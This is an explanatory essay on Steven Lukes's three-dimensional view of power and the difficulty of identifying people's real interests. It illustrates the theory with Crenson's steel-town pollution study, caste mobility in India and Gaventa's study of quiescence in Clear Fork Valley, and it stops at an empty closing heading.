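# Lukes's third dimension of power and the problem of identifying real interests

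## What is the third dimension of power?

In political theory and sociology, the third dimension of power is power that secures people's compliance by shaping what they believe and want, so that they have no complaint and no open conflict arises. The British social theorist Steven Lukes introduced the concept in 1974 in a short book, *Power: A Radical View*. Lukes (2005) reprinted the 1974 text almost unaltered and added two chapters that correct parts of it and defend the rest.

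The book came out of a dispute over who ruled the United States. In the 1950s two American sociologists, C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter, argued that small elites dominated the country and its cities. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, answered that neither had examined a series of actual decisions to see whether the supposed elite got its way. After that, the dispute was as much about what should count as evidence of power as about American democracy. Lukes joined it by asking how the powerful get the people they dominate to comply, and to do so willingly, a question he later admitted was narrower than his title.

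Suppose a miner lives in a valley where one company owns the mine, the houses, the store and most of the land. His wages are low and the dust is bad for his lungs. He has never joined a union or signed a petition, and when a researcher asks about the company, he says he has no complaint. Does the company have power over him?

### Three views of power

Dahl looks for power in open disagreements, where people want different things and one side wins. Lukes calls this view one-dimensional. For *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of the city of New Haven, Dahl took three contested areas (urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations) and counted whose proposals succeeded and whose failed. Different people won in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. On the one-dimensional view, a person's interests are the policy preferences he reveals by taking part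 in politics. The miner has revealed no preferences and lost no vote or argument, so a researcher using Dahl's method would find no sign of power over him.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that a group can also win by keeping a matter from ever coming to a decision. They called this "nondecision-making", and Lukes calls their view two-dimensional. They described how Baltimore's mayor and business leaders made appointments and set up task forces to stop the demands of black residents from growing into threatening issues. A researcher who follows them must look for grievances that never reached the political arena, and so would ask what the miner says at home. If he complains about the dust there but thinks it useless to raise the matter, the researcher would count his silence as an effect of the company's power. If he has no grievance even at home, Bachrach and Baratz would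 presume that he agrees with the way things are. They conceded that observation could not show whether universal acquiescence was genuine, and suggested that the problem might be one for a philosopher.

Lukes begins with that contented miner. He argues that both earlier views assume power exists only in conflict because that is where it is easiest to see. But one person can also have power over another by influencing what the other wants, and this may be the most effective kind of power because it leaves no opposition to suppress. People may accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, because they think it natural and unchangeable, or because they believe that God ordained it. The means of influence are mostly ordinary, such as control of information, the mass media, and the way children grow up. Dahl had written that leaders shape their constituents' preferences as well as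 respond to them, but his method gave him no way to investigate this.

On the three-dimensional view, a researcher would ask how the miner came to have no complaint, including who pays the schoolteacher, who owns the newspaper, and whether anyone has told him what the dust does. The answers might show that the company helped make him content, or they might not. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whose list Lukes reproduces, gave several other reasons why people put up with domination: they resist in secret, they get enough in return, they go along for the sake of esteem or identity, they lack the means to rebel, or force and inertia hold them in place. Tilly thought that all of these operate, and Lukes agrees. The third dimension covers only the remaining possibility, that people do not see where their interests lie because someone has misled or silenced them, or because they have no other way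 of looking at their situation. The miner's silence may be a result of this kind of power, but a researcher would need further evidence to show that it is.

Not every influence on a person's wants qualifies either. Lukes borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor: most people come to like the food they ate as children, but saying that their culture dominates them through this taste would make the word "domination" meaningless. A person or organised group must also have been able to act differently. They need not intend the effect, or even know of it, as long as they could have found out. A drug company that markets a dangerous medicine without testing it exercises power over its customers, but in Lukes's judgement cigarette makers did not do so before anybody suspected that smoking was harmful. Likewise, the mine owners' silence about the dust may have been an exercise of power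 if they could have learned of the danger by asking a doctor, but not if they had no way of knowing.

### Subjective and real interests

Lukes regards the three views as interpretations of one underlying concept. A definition of power has to say which of the effects people have on one another matter, and in 1974 he answered that A exercises power over B "when A affects B in a manner contrary to ...". The views therefore disagree about what B's interests are. For Dahl they are the preferences that B acts on in politics. Bachrach and Baratz add the grievances that B holds but cannot get others to hear. Lukes classes both as subjective interests, because B is aware of them and could state them. He adds B's real interests, which he explains in 1974 as what B would choose if able to choose under conditions of "relative autonomy", and above all independently of A's power. Lukes and later writers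 have since offered quite different accounts of what makes an interest real.

This distinction lets Lukes describe latent conflict, a clash between the interests of those who exercise power and the real interests of the people they exclude. It is latent because, on Lukes's assumption, the two sides would want incompatible things if the excluded became aware of their interests, which may never happen. The company in the valley has an interest in cheap coal. If the miner would demand ventilation that the company does not want to pay for, once he knew about the dust and had nothing to fear from his landlord, then he and the company are in latent conflict today, even while he tells the researcher that all is well. A patient researcher may draw out a grievance that a man is hiding, since he knows what he wants, but a man in latent conflict may not have a grievance to reveal.

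Applying the definition to the miner requires a claim about his real interests. The company clearly affects him, since it sets his wage and his rent and decides how much dust he breathes. Whether it does so contrary to his interests depends on what they are. If they are whatever he says they are, the answer is no, however the company won his approval. An employer who had lied to him about the dust for thirty years would be judged as innocent as one who had told him the truth and won his consent. To reach any other verdict, someone has to say that the miner has an interest he does not voice, such as healthy lungs, and that the company has damaged it.

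The conclusion that the company has no power over the miner also rests on a claim about his interests. Anyone who infers it from his silence assumes that he has no interests beyond those he states. Lukes rightly objects that his predecessors treat this assumption as a neutral starting point, when it rules out by definition the possibility that anyone has manipulated a consensus. The miner may still be right about his own life, but his word alone does not settle what his interests are.

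On this account, power is partly a moral notion. To say that something is in a person's interests is to give them at least an initial claim to it, so people with different political values will see power in different places. Lukes accepts this and calls power an "essentially contested" concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for a concept whose proper use people will dispute endlessly. Yet he also insists that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Critics have doubted that these two positions are compatible. The difficulty hardly arises in the case of the miner's lungs, because almost nobody disputes the value of breathing, which leaves only the factual question of what he would choose if he knew the risk and could speak freely. It is much more apparent when the interest is, say, equality and the people concerned belong to a tradition that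 honours rank.

The factual question is a counterfactual one, about what would have happened if something had been different. Every statement that A has exercised power over B implies that B would have acted, thought or felt differently if not for A, and Lukes points out that this is also true of Dahl's findings. In an open conflict, the counterfactual is easy to establish because the losing side has said what it wanted. The miner has said nothing, so a researcher must find other grounds for saying what he would have wanted, and must also show how the company kept him from wanting it.

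### What Lukes changed

By 2005 Lukes judged his own definition "entirely unsatisfactory in several respects", partly because it covered only the exercise of power. He now held that power is a capacity, which its holder may never use or need to use. He calls confusing a capacity with its use the "exercise fallacy". He also warns against confusing power with the resources that go into it. The United States, for example, had far more weapons than its enemies in Vietnam and did not prevail. In the valley, if the miner's father saw what happened to men who complained and taught his son to keep quiet, the company may do nothing for a generation and remain as powerful as before. Lukes would say it is more powerful, other things being equal, because it now gets its way without effort.

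The 1974 definition also treated all power over others as harmful to them, which Lukes came to think was plainly wrong. Teachers, parents, therapists and orchestra conductors have power over people and often use it for those people's good, and a law that makes drivers wear seat belts overrides what some of them want in order to protect them. Lukes therefore widened his definition of power in social life to the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting the interests of others, for better or for worse. Domination is one kind of power, the ability to constrain other people's choices, by coercion or by securing their willing compliance, in a way that impedes them from living "as their own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he takes from Spinoza. He says that his subject in 1974 was really domination.

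After this revision, the problem of identifying real interests remains, but it now arises in deciding which cases of power count as domination. A company that forces its miners to wear masks, over their protests, has power over them and may well be doing them good. A company that has taught its miners to laugh at masks also has power over them. To call only the second case domination, one must still say what is good for miners, or what they would want if the company had not influenced their judgement. Lukes also withdrew the old text's assumption that each person has a single set of interests that all point the same way. A miner has an interest in his lungs, but also in his wage, his house and his standing among his neighbours, and these may conflict. Some of what looks like a failure to see his own interests could be a trade-off he has knowingly made.

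Much of the new material in the 2005 edition responds to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose followers often read him as holding that power produces the very person who has the wants. If that were entirely true, it would make no sense to ask what the miner would want apart from power, because there would be no miner apart from power. Lukes replies that Foucault's evidence does not support so sweeping a claim, and that Foucault himself retreated from it late in life. Lukes needs this reply because his approach assumes that people can be under another's power to a greater or lesser degree, and that the difference shows in what they want.

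A different criticism concerns how such power works. In *Lukes on power* (2010), the philosopher Daniel Little finds the word "dimensions" misleading because it suggests quantities that vary independently, whereas Lukes describes several tools that the powerful can use. More seriously, Little complains that the book analyses the meaning of "power" but has little on the institutions and resources that give some groups an advantage. This is a little harsh on the 2005 chapters, which do discuss mechanisms, including John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian women learned submission and the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory that social rank becomes ingrained in bodily habits. But Lukes has the same worry about parts of this literature. He writes that talk of "internalising" a culture too often hides the lack of an explanation, and he asks whether Bourdieu's theory is more than a suggestive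 metaphor.

The third edition (2021) keeps the 1974 text and the 2005 chapters and adds two more, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension". The first of these covers domination, which Lukes's original definition did not distinguish from power over others. According to the description carried by the bookseller Akademika, the edition develops the theory and illustrates it with empirical cases.

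## How did Lukes propose to show that power had prevented a grievance?

A researcher who suspects that the coal company has shaped the miner's contentment has to explain why he never complained, and there is no letter, vote or quarrel for her to examine. Two of Dahl's allies thought this made the enquiry hopeless. Nelson Polsby pointed out that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, and asked how anyone could decide which of them mattered. He was willing to study outcomes that many residents had wanted and failed to get, but not others that an outsider proposed. Raymond Wolfinger considered a researcher who has a theory of how people in the miner's position would behave if left to themselves. If the miner behaves differently, either somebody has exercised power over him or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

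Lukes answers that power may have prevented a grievance even if nobody can show that it did. This is true, but it doesn't help distinguish cases where this happened from cases where it didn't. More usefully, he also explains what a researcher would have to show.

### A counterfactual and a mechanism

The researcher must justify the counterfactual, that the miner would have complained if the company had behaved differently, and identify the mechanism by which the company kept him from complaining. If she finds only that miners in the next valley breathe the same dust, work for a different owner and complain loudly, the first valley's silence could still be due to the men's church, their higher wages or the memory of a failed strike. She might instead find only a mechanism, such as the company paying for school textbooks that leave out lung disease. If miners elsewhere grew up with franker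 textbooks and do not complain either, the omission probably made no difference. She needs both to answer Wolfinger, because a mechanism that she can trace, and that is absent where people do complain, gives her a reason to attribute the silence to the company before doubting her theory.

Suppose the company newspaper and the local preacher both tell the miner that the dust is harmless, and either would have convinced him. He would be content even without the company. Lukes says that the company has still exercised power in the "operative" sense, and he reserves "effective" for cases in which one party's action changes the result. The counterfactual here must be that the miner would have complained if neither the newspaper nor the preacher had misled him. Suitable comparisons are harder to find, since a valley without the company may well have a similar preacher. Lukes mentions this problem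 but does not pursue it.

The mechanism may also be a failure to act. The researcher then explains one non-event, the missing complaint, by another. Lukes sees no objection in principle, provided that the researcher can say what the missing action would have led to. If a letter from the company doctor would have sent the men to the union, the doctor's silence is a cause of their not complaining. But Lukes still requires that someone could have acted differently. Many people on ordinary incomes cannot find decent housing in large cities because of the separate decisions of renters, lenders, developers and planners. Lukes calls this a structural problem, and speaks of power only where identifiable people, such as politicians who ignore a remedy, could have made a difference.

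By 2005 Lukes had also asked researchers to look for things that the first two dimensions of power cannot explain. This standard is hard to meet, because fear and the control of agendas explain a great deal of silence.

### Two steel towns

Lukes's model is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), in which the American political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why many cities had failed to make an issue of their dirty air. Crenson showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully account for the differences between cities. He also compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949, while Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organisation. Gary had a strong party and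 a single dominant company, U.S. Steel, which had built the town.

U.S. Steel did little to cause the delay. For a long time its reputation kept people from raising the matter, because they anticipated how the company would react. When campaigners did raise it, they could not get the company to take a position. One of them remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, "and pat you on the head". He thought an open fight might have accomplished something. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and even then the company influenced the ordinance's content without acting.

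To see whether the pattern held more widely, Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept silent about pollution. Strong parties also held the issue back, since clean air is not the kind of specific favour that party machines hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to emerge, which Crenson attributed to the party's wish to gain influence with industry. On that finding, Gary's party should have hastened the ordinance, which puts more of the blame for the delay on U.S. Steel. But the correlations are too weak to settle a single case. Lukes notes that the highest was 0.61 and that most lay between 0.20 and 0.40, and he concludes that Crenson offers highly plausible hypotheses with weak statistical support.

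East Chicago provides a reasonable counterfactual because its people were much like those of Gary, breathed much the same air, and acted thirteen years earlier. If East Chicago had been as slow to act as Gary, the case against U.S. Steel would have been much weaker, so Polsby's complaint that such claims cannot be refuted fails here. Lukes admits that Gary is an unusually easy case, since informed residents would very likely choose clean air if they could.

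Lukes makes one important reservation, which is that clean air must not lead to job losses. In the 1970s, according to Time magazine, U.S. Steel shut a complex of ten 65-year-old furnaces in Gary, saying that it could not curb their fumes for the moment. This put 2,500 jobs at risk in a city where unemployment was already close to 15 per cent. The closure came long after the ordinance and is not evidence of what residents feared in the 1950s, but it suggests that a fear for jobs would have been reasonable. A steelworker who kept quiet may have knowingly put up with the smoke for the sake of his wages.

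In 2005 Lukes replied that such a worker's real or best interest was to have both clean air and a job, which would require pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town lost out by cleaning up. He may be right, but this changes the counterfactual. East Chicago indicates what people like those in Gary did without a single dominant employer. It had no national controls either, so it cannot show what they would have demanded if such controls had existed.

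Crenson's own analysis contains another explanation that does not require anyone to have shaped what residents wanted. A few firms bear the cost of controlling pollution, so they resist hard, while the benefit is spread so thinly over everybody that few people have much reason to campaign. Pollution could therefore stay off the agenda for years even if every resident disliked it.

Crenson's study is weakest as evidence of the third dimension. Campaigners in Gary had a grievance and lost, at first because nobody would discuss the matter and later because the company would not argue. Bachrach and Baratz could have described most of this, and Lukes places the book on the borderline between the second and third views. Crenson suggests that local institutions influence what people choose to care about and can keep a minority's opinion from becoming the majority's. But he interviewed political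 leaders, who are not the best sources on what steelworkers' families thought about the soot. Lukes concludes that U.S. Steel prevented the citizens' interest in clean air from being "acted on", but whether it also prevented them from feeling a grievance remains open.

### Abnormal times

Researchers often have no East Chicago to use as a comparison. If a church or a party governs a whole country, for example, there is no similar population outside its reach. Lukes therefore suggests watching the same people when control over them weakens. He takes the idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who noticed in his *Prison Notebooks* that a subordinate group may profess one view of the world and act on another. In "normal times" it follows the view that it has borrowed from its superiors and sincerely believes to be its own. The group's own view appears only occasionally, "in flashes",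 when it acts as a whole.

Lukes keeps Gramsci's practical advice to look at how people behave in "abnormal times", when the apparatus of power is gone or relaxed. He does not insist that a social group has its own view of the world. Gramsci's example is the Catholic Church, which lost followers on a vast scale when the French Revolution cut it off from them. Lukes adds the Czechs in 1968, when their Communist leaders relaxed censorship, until Soviet-led troops invaded in August. He gives that case a single sentence, and says that such evidence is instructive but not conclusive.

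When people start to make demands soon after the censors withdraw, it is fair to infer that their earlier silence depended on the censors. But some Czechs may have had no quarrel with the system until they could read about alternatives, while others had surely wanted change for years and told only their friends. Fear explains the silence of the second group, so theirs is not a case of the third dimension. The demands of 1968 look the same in either case, so the researcher needs evidence from before the loosening, such as diaries, private letters or the jokes people told at home. If the grievance already appears there, control was hiding it, but if it is absent and grows as people learn what the authorities had kept from them, control more likely stopped it from forming.

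Even then, fresh persuasion may be responsible, because an upheaval brings in new influences as it removes old ones. French revolutionaries separated priests from their parishioners, but they also closed churches and campaigned against Christian worship. A peasant who stopped going to mass in 1794 may have been following his own judgement at last, or he may have been persuaded by the new mayor.

Gramsci's explanation of the Church's success raises a deeper problem. He thought the Church kept the faithful by tirelessly repeating its arguments and by maintaining a body of intellectuals to give those arguments dignity. If faith does fade once the repetition stops, then it depended on the repetition. But belief in elections might also fade if schools and newspapers never mentioned them again, and needing repetition doesn't make a belief mistaken or harmful to the person who holds it.

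Identifying the mechanism of power helps with some of these difficulties. If the researcher knows what the authorities suppressed, she can ask whether people changed their minds when they learned it, before any new movement had reached them. In the miner's valley, she would check whether the men turned against the company when a visiting doctor told them about the condition of their lungs or when a union offered them strike pay. John Gaventa later looked for this kind of evidence in an Appalachian valley.

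### Ways out of a low caste

Upheavals are rare, but people also get chances to leave a low position in ordinary times. Lukes proposes to look at how people respond to the chances they perceive, since they can't act on those they haven't noticed. He tries this approach on the Indian caste system because it is the obvious candidate for a hierarchy that people at the bottom sincerely accept. A critic might say that an outsider who doubts their acceptance is only imposing a preference for equality.

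The first evidence comes from the Indian sociologist M. N. Srinivas. In 1952 he described how a low caste could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting the rites of the Brahmins, the priestly caste at the top. This process, which he called "Sanskritization", usually followed a gain in wealth, though education and political power also seemed to matter. Lukes says low castes very often seized the chance to rise, even though caste was in theory hereditary and fixed and they had no right to Brahmin customs.

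Lukes himself raises an obvious objection, that people who rise within a hierarchy accept the hierarchy. He answers that by rising they were doing what their professed beliefs ruled out, and so displayed the gap between thought and action that Gramsci had described. This shows that they did not accept their own place, but not that they objected to the hierarchy itself, since a family that rises may be content to look down on those below it.

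He therefore turns to evidence that he finds more telling. One study of an Indian village found that after universal suffrage was introduced, respect for age, caste cohesion and the importance of family status declined over five successive council elections. At various times Untouchables, the people at the bottom of the caste system, also converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which each proclaimed some form of equality and offered the hope of escape from caste discrimination. B. R. Ambedkar, himself born an Untouchable, declared in 1936 that "religion is for men, not men for religion", and in 1956 he led a mass conversion to Buddhism.

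Conversion is better evidence than climbing within the caste hierarchy, because converts leave the hierarchy and often suffer for it. Lukes records in a note that caste lines survived among Indian Christians and Muslims, so converts were often disappointed, but they had still hoped to escape caste. It is harder to say when they began to hope for this. Missionaries and political leaders had worked to persuade them, so a convert of 1956 may have acquired his grievance from Ambedkar. People who did not convert may have been content, afraid, or unwilling to lose their neighbours, and we can learn little about them from the conversions.

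This evidence also fits the third dimension awkwardly. Lukes says it supports the claim that low castes had internalised their status as a consequence of power. But the more readily people leave when they get the chance, the less reason there is to think they had internalised their status. They may have hated their position all along and waited. Scholars have since argued at length about which is true of quiet subordinates. The most useful evidence for the third dimension would be people first ignoring a real chance of escape, then taking it once they have heard that their rank is not part of the natural order.

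### Relative autonomy

In all three sources, Lukes looks for people who choose while A's power over them is weaker or absent. This condition is the relative autonomy in his 1974 account of real interests, where he used it to answer a danger in his own theory. If A may override B's wishes in the name of B's real interests, any tyrant can claim to be acting for B's good. Lukes replies that it is for B, not A, to identify those interests by choosing under relative autonomy, "e.g. through democratic participation".

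The autonomy is relative because nobody chooses free of all influence. For the miner, it would be enough that the company could not sack him, evict him or control what he knew about the dust, even though his upbringing, friends and church would still influence him. Lukes does not say how much of A's power must be removed or how much influence from others may remain. He concedes in a note that his argument needs a sustained discussion of autonomy, and refers readers to another of his books.

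Political participation can serve as evidence of real interests only when it is independent of A's power, and the researcher has to establish that independence separately. If participation were enough by itself, Dahl's method would have been adequate. Gary held elections throughout the years in which it had no ordinance, but U.S. Steel's reputation influenced them. Organisers of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue after a balanced briefing, have since tried to create conditions for independent participation.

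Lukes gave a better illustration in 2005, drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Women who joined these groups quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference, even though no revolution was going on around them. Lukes considers this evidence compelling only if the researcher can show that no "third source" of pressure was at work on the members. The researcher would want to know who ran the meetings and whether a woman could defend the old customs there without embarrassment.

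## What did Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley find?

John Gaventa studied a real valley much like the contented miner's. In 1971, just out of university, he volunteered on a student project about the large landowners of the Appalachian coalfields, who paid very little property tax to the surrounding communities. One of the largest was the American Association, a British company based in London. Gaventa was about to start graduate work in Britain, so residents asked him to find out who owned their land and to tell the owners how bad things were. This work led to an Oxford doctorate and then a book, *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), which is the best-known attempt to observe the third dimension of power in the field.

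Clear Fork Valley lies between two mountain ridges on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. Gaventa estimated that one company, the American Association, owned 90 per cent of it. *In Appalachia* (1973), an angry article about the valley in the magazine Southern Exposure, gives a figure of about 85 per cent, or 50,000 acres. More than two million tons of coal left this land every year, mostly for two electricity companies, while 30 per cent of the workforce was unemployed. The company's chairman, Sir Denys Lowson, was a former Lord Mayor of London who controlled an estimated 88 companies. The American Association accounted for about half of one per cent of his wealth.

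Gaventa's teachers had led him to expect citizens with such grievances to organise, but he found little sign of it. He called this quiescence, meaning the absence of protest despite glaring inequality. He wanted to know what caused quiescence and under what conditions rebellion begins.

Gaventa was trying to explain something that had not happened, so he could not just observe council meetings. He traced almost a century of the valley's history through archives, tax and voting records, and interviews. Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on the book's opening chapter, shows that he looked for much the same evidence as Lukes, including how people responded to outside help, and that he also wanted both a counterfactual and a mechanism. If he could find neither, he would conclude that the valley's quiet might reflect a genuine consensus.

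### How the company took the valley

In the late 1880s a young Scottish-Canadian promoter, Alexander Arthur, decided that the country around Cumberland Gap would become a centre of iron, coal and steel. Between 1888 and 1892, British investors put $20 million into the area and built the town of Middlesborough, one valley over from Clear Fork. The American Association acquired an estimated 80,000 acres. Many families sold for fifty cents or a dollar an acre without knowing what the coal was worth, and one whole mountain reportedly sold for a hog rifle. Residents also said that agents had a man jailed and then offered to post his bond in return for his land, and that they burned out families who refused to sell. These stories are hard to check because many courthouse records from those years have burned or disappeared.

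In 1893 a financial panic ruined the boom town. A federal court ordered an auction of the 80,000 acres, on which the company had borrowed $1.5 million. The company changed the "Limited" in its name to "Incorporated", kept essentially the same shareholders, and bought the land back for $25,000. The auctioneer became its general manager soon afterwards. Creditors sued for fraud, but the records of those suits are missing too.

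Gaventa argues that the company went beyond this most visible kind of power and also remade local values, by teaching people to see its arrival as progress and the mountaineers' way of life as backward. There is plenty of evidence that some people promoted this view. A writer in *Harper's Magazine* saw the last mountaineers passing away "before the breath of civilization", and one in *Scribner's* praised the company's "parental character". In 1891 Middlesborough held a three-hour mass meeting to thank the company's officers.

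But this shows what promoters, journalists and townspeople with money in the boom believed. Mountaineers did not write for *Harper's*, and few can have had much reason to thank the officers. According to an account from 1905, the company was on the best of terms with its 200 to 300 mountain tenants, who helped to protect its property, but tenants have good reason to seem friendly to a landlord who can evict them. *Southern Exposure* also reported that in the 1970s men on the porches of their company-owned houses would commonly point to a mountain and say, "They stole it from my daddy." A family that hands down this story has not accepted the company's version of events, though it may well have concluded that nothing can be done.

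### The strikes of 1929 to 1933

During the Depression the miners did rebel. Coal companies cut wages, and when the main union, the United Mine Workers, won nothing for the miners of south-eastern Kentucky, many of them turned to the Communist-led National Miners Union. It called a strike for New Year's Day 1932. Employers evicted and blacklisted strikers, sheriffs' deputies jailed and beat organisers, and preachers and local newspapers warned that Communists denied God. The strike soon collapsed.

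The episode supports Gaventa in one respect, because it is hard to reconcile with a common explanation of Appalachian poverty, which held that the region's culture made people passive and fatalistic. These miners walked out in the worst winter of the Depression, against armed men. Their passivity before and afterwards must be partly due to circumstances, and a defeat on this scale would make anybody careful.

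It is much weaker evidence that power had shaped what the miners wanted. They knew they were hungry and whom to blame, and they acted when a union turned up with an organisation and relief supplies. Their opponents then beat them mainly by force. The warnings about atheism come closer to the third dimension, because they turned religious miners against a union that was fighting for their wages. Yet the warnings were largely true. A devout man who left the union when he learned its leaders' views on religion was acting on his own conviction, unless someone can show that the coal companies had given it to him. Gaventa reasonably treats such appeals as a resource that only one side had in any quantity, but an unequal argument does not prove that anyone had manufactured the miners' beliefs.

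### Taxes that nobody raised

Forty years later the company's property tax should have been the easiest issue in local politics. In Claiborne County, on the Tennessee side, the American Association owned 44,000 acres, 17 per cent of the county's land surface and perhaps 90 per cent of its coal reserves, but in 1970 it provided only 3 per cent of local revenue. Assessors valued large tracts of untouched coal at $25 an acre, less than the cheapest farmland in the county. Other taxpayers made up the difference or went without, in counties desperately short of money for schools and health care.

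Gaventa called his chapter on local politics "Voting and vulnerability", and vulnerability explains much of the silence. The company was landlord to much of the valley, and everyone knew it could evict its tenants, so a tenant who said nothing about taxes had judged his situation correctly. Southern Exposure reported that one winter the company gave Lewis Lowe, who had worked in the mines for 46 years, three days to leave his house with his wife and six children because strip miners were coming. He was evicted again before he had saved enough to buy half an acre. The company's general manager said openly that both sides would be better off if the people left its land.

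The taxes were a non-issue in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. People had been afraid to raise the matter, and when campaigners eventually demanded that officials enforce the law, the officials did not act and the company's assessments hardly changed. To place the case in the third dimension, one would have to find residents who thought it right that the company should pay so little, or who had never thought of its taxes as something a county could change. Some people probably felt that way, but votes and tax rolls don't distinguish them from people who stayed silent out of fear.

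Other Tennessee coal counties also taxed land companies lightly. In 1971 nine companies held about 35 per cent of the land and 85 per cent of the coal wealth in the state's five main coal counties, but paid less than 4 per cent of local revenue. If the American Association's hold on people's minds were the main cause of low taxation, one would expect counties with different landlords to have collected more. More likely, landowners everywhere found county officials easy to influence.

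### The union election

Gaventa's most puzzling case concerns the miners' own union. In 1969 Joseph "Jock" Yablonski ran against Tony Boyle, the president of the United Mine Workers. He accused Boyle of corruption and dictatorial rule and promised to restore democracy to the union. The miners of District 19, which covered Clear Fork Valley, had at least as much to gain from reform as miners elsewhere, but they voted overwhelmingly for Boyle.

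Gaventa explains this by applying his model a second time, with the union's leaders as the powerful party. The United Mine Workers had brought wages, pensions and hospitals to the coalfields, and in many homes a portrait of its old president, John L. Lewis, hung beside those of Roosevelt and Kennedy. Members had come to depend on the union and identify with whoever led it, and had little practice in questioning its leaders. Their loyalty is one of the better candidates for a shaped preference, since it seems to have been real and to have outlasted the leadership that earned it.

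The 1969 vote is poor evidence of loyalty. Yablonski alleged massive fraud and sued to overturn the result. On New Year's Eve gunmen murdered him, his wife and his daughter. Juries later convicted Boyle of ordering the killing and officials of District 19 of helping to arrange it. In 1972 a federal court invalidated the election because of what *Miners pick new president* (1972), a report in the radical Detroit newspaper Fifth Estate, called "massive irregularities in the voting". Nobody can say how many of the Boyle votes in District 19 were genuine, or how many of the genuine ones came from frightened men.

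The rerun later that year is more informative, because federal officials supervised it. The reform candidate, Arnold Miller, won nationally, but Boyle still had many supporters in District 19. By then members had a secret ballot and knew about the murders, so fear of being found out explains less of his support. Some of his remaining supporters had an ordinary motive, since retired miners could vote and Boyle had raised their pensions shortly before the 1969 election. The rest of the support may well be loyalty of the kind Gaventa describes, but no figures show how much of it there was.

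### The later protests

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, residents began to organise. They founded a development council to bring in industry and housing, but for five years the company denied it land to build on. They asked for half an acre of the company's 50,000 for a health clinic, and the company would not consider it. Most churches refused to host their meetings, and one that allowed them burned down in 1975. The residents still set up a clinic and a number of small community enterprises.

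Residents also made their own media. Judson Abraham's conference paper *Extending Gaventa* (2016) interprets these community media projects through Foucault's idea of speaking the truth at some risk, and argues that making them changed how people saw themselves. This would be the kind of change the third dimension predicts. A plainer possibility is that people who already resented the company found out how many of their neighbours did too. Learning this makes it safer to protest but does not alter what anyone wants.

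Abraham also thinks Gaventa should have counted welfare fraud as resistance to officials who were trying to make recipients into a certain kind of person. Some of it may have been, but a family short of money has reason enough to cheat without meaning to resist. Like silence, an act that people hide from the authorities can be explained in several ways.

Clearer evidence comes from a few years after the book came out, when a group of miners, farmers and housewives in one of the towns it describes invited Gaventa to discuss it. He recalled in *A lesson on power and the abstruse* (2016) that they had worked through the dense diagram of power in the first chapter and used it to plan a local political party, the "Time for a Change Party", which later removed a corrupt mayor. Gaventa tells this as a lesson about never underestimating readers. It also suggests that the group had no doubt about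 their interests, since they wanted to be rid of the mayor before they opened the book and used it to work out how.

### How defeat becomes acceptance

Gaventa uses these findings to build a model that links Lukes's three dimensions in a sequence. A powerful group, A, wins open contests with a weaker group, B, because it has more money, jobs and votes. A uses part of what it wins to build barriers, such as rules, threats and friendly officials, that keep B's complaints out of politics, and to spread a flattering account of its own position through newspapers, schools and churches. After repeated losses, B expects to lose and stops trying. A no longer has to respond to B's challenges, so it can put more effort into the barriers and the flattering account. In Gaventa's words, "Power serves to create power. Powerlessness serves to re-enforce powerlessness."

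Rebellion has to undo this in roughly the reverse order. B must come to see its condition as a grievance, then organise and get past the barriers, and only then can it win an open contest. Outside allies or new resources may start the process, and success on one issue may give people the confidence to take up another. The order is the model's most distinctive claim, and researchers can check it. If power had shaped people's wants, they should stay quiet for a time even after it is safe to speak, while they work out that they have something to complain about.

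Gaventa names several mechanisms by which defeat turns into acceptance, and some support the third dimension better than others. Anticipated defeat is the best documented in the valley, but by itself it is only prudence. It becomes more than prudence if it hardens into a habit, so that people go on feeling helpless after the danger has passed, or come to despise themselves for their failure. The time to look for this is after the danger passes, but in Clear Fork Valley it never quite passed while Gaventa was there, because the company still owned the houses.

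Control of information certainly played a part. Residents had to ask a student to find out who owned their land, so they cannot have known whom to petition or sue. But they also told him that things were bad. The company's obscurity kept them from knowing who was responsible, which is a serious obstacle to protest but is different from not knowing one's interests.

The claim that the mountaineers adopted the powerful group's values has the weakest support, because so much of the evidence comes from what the powerful published. Some mountaineers plausibly came to think of themselves as backward after decades of hearing it from outsiders, but their own accounts, such as the stories of stolen land, mostly suggest otherwise.

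The last mechanism is that the powerless are denied practice in politics. Gaventa borrows here from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who described a "culture of silence" among people who have never had a say in their own affairs. On this view, people develop political ideas by taking part in politics, so those whom the powerful have shut out for generations hold vague or inconsistent opinions that change with the company they are in. The same man might curse the landlord at home and praise him in town, and mean it both times. This is perhaps Gaventa's most useful addition to Lukes, because it does not require anybody to have planted a false belief. It also fits the union case, since members had so little practice in questioning their leaders. But if people's views are unformed rather than suppressed, a researcher looking for their real interests may have no settled preference to uncover.

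Across the cases, Gaventa has strong evidence that the company and its allies kept grievances out of politics for generations. His evidence that they prevented grievances from forming is suggestive at best, and strongest for the union vote. The model's rule for recognising a genuine consensus helps less than it seems to. The company dominated the valley and the landlord had influence over the press and the churches, so anyone who looks for a mechanism that could have shaped people's wants will find one. Distinguishing shaped wants from fear therefore depends almost entirely on establishing what people would have wanted without the company's power, and those who remained silent provide very little evidence of that.

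### What one valley can support

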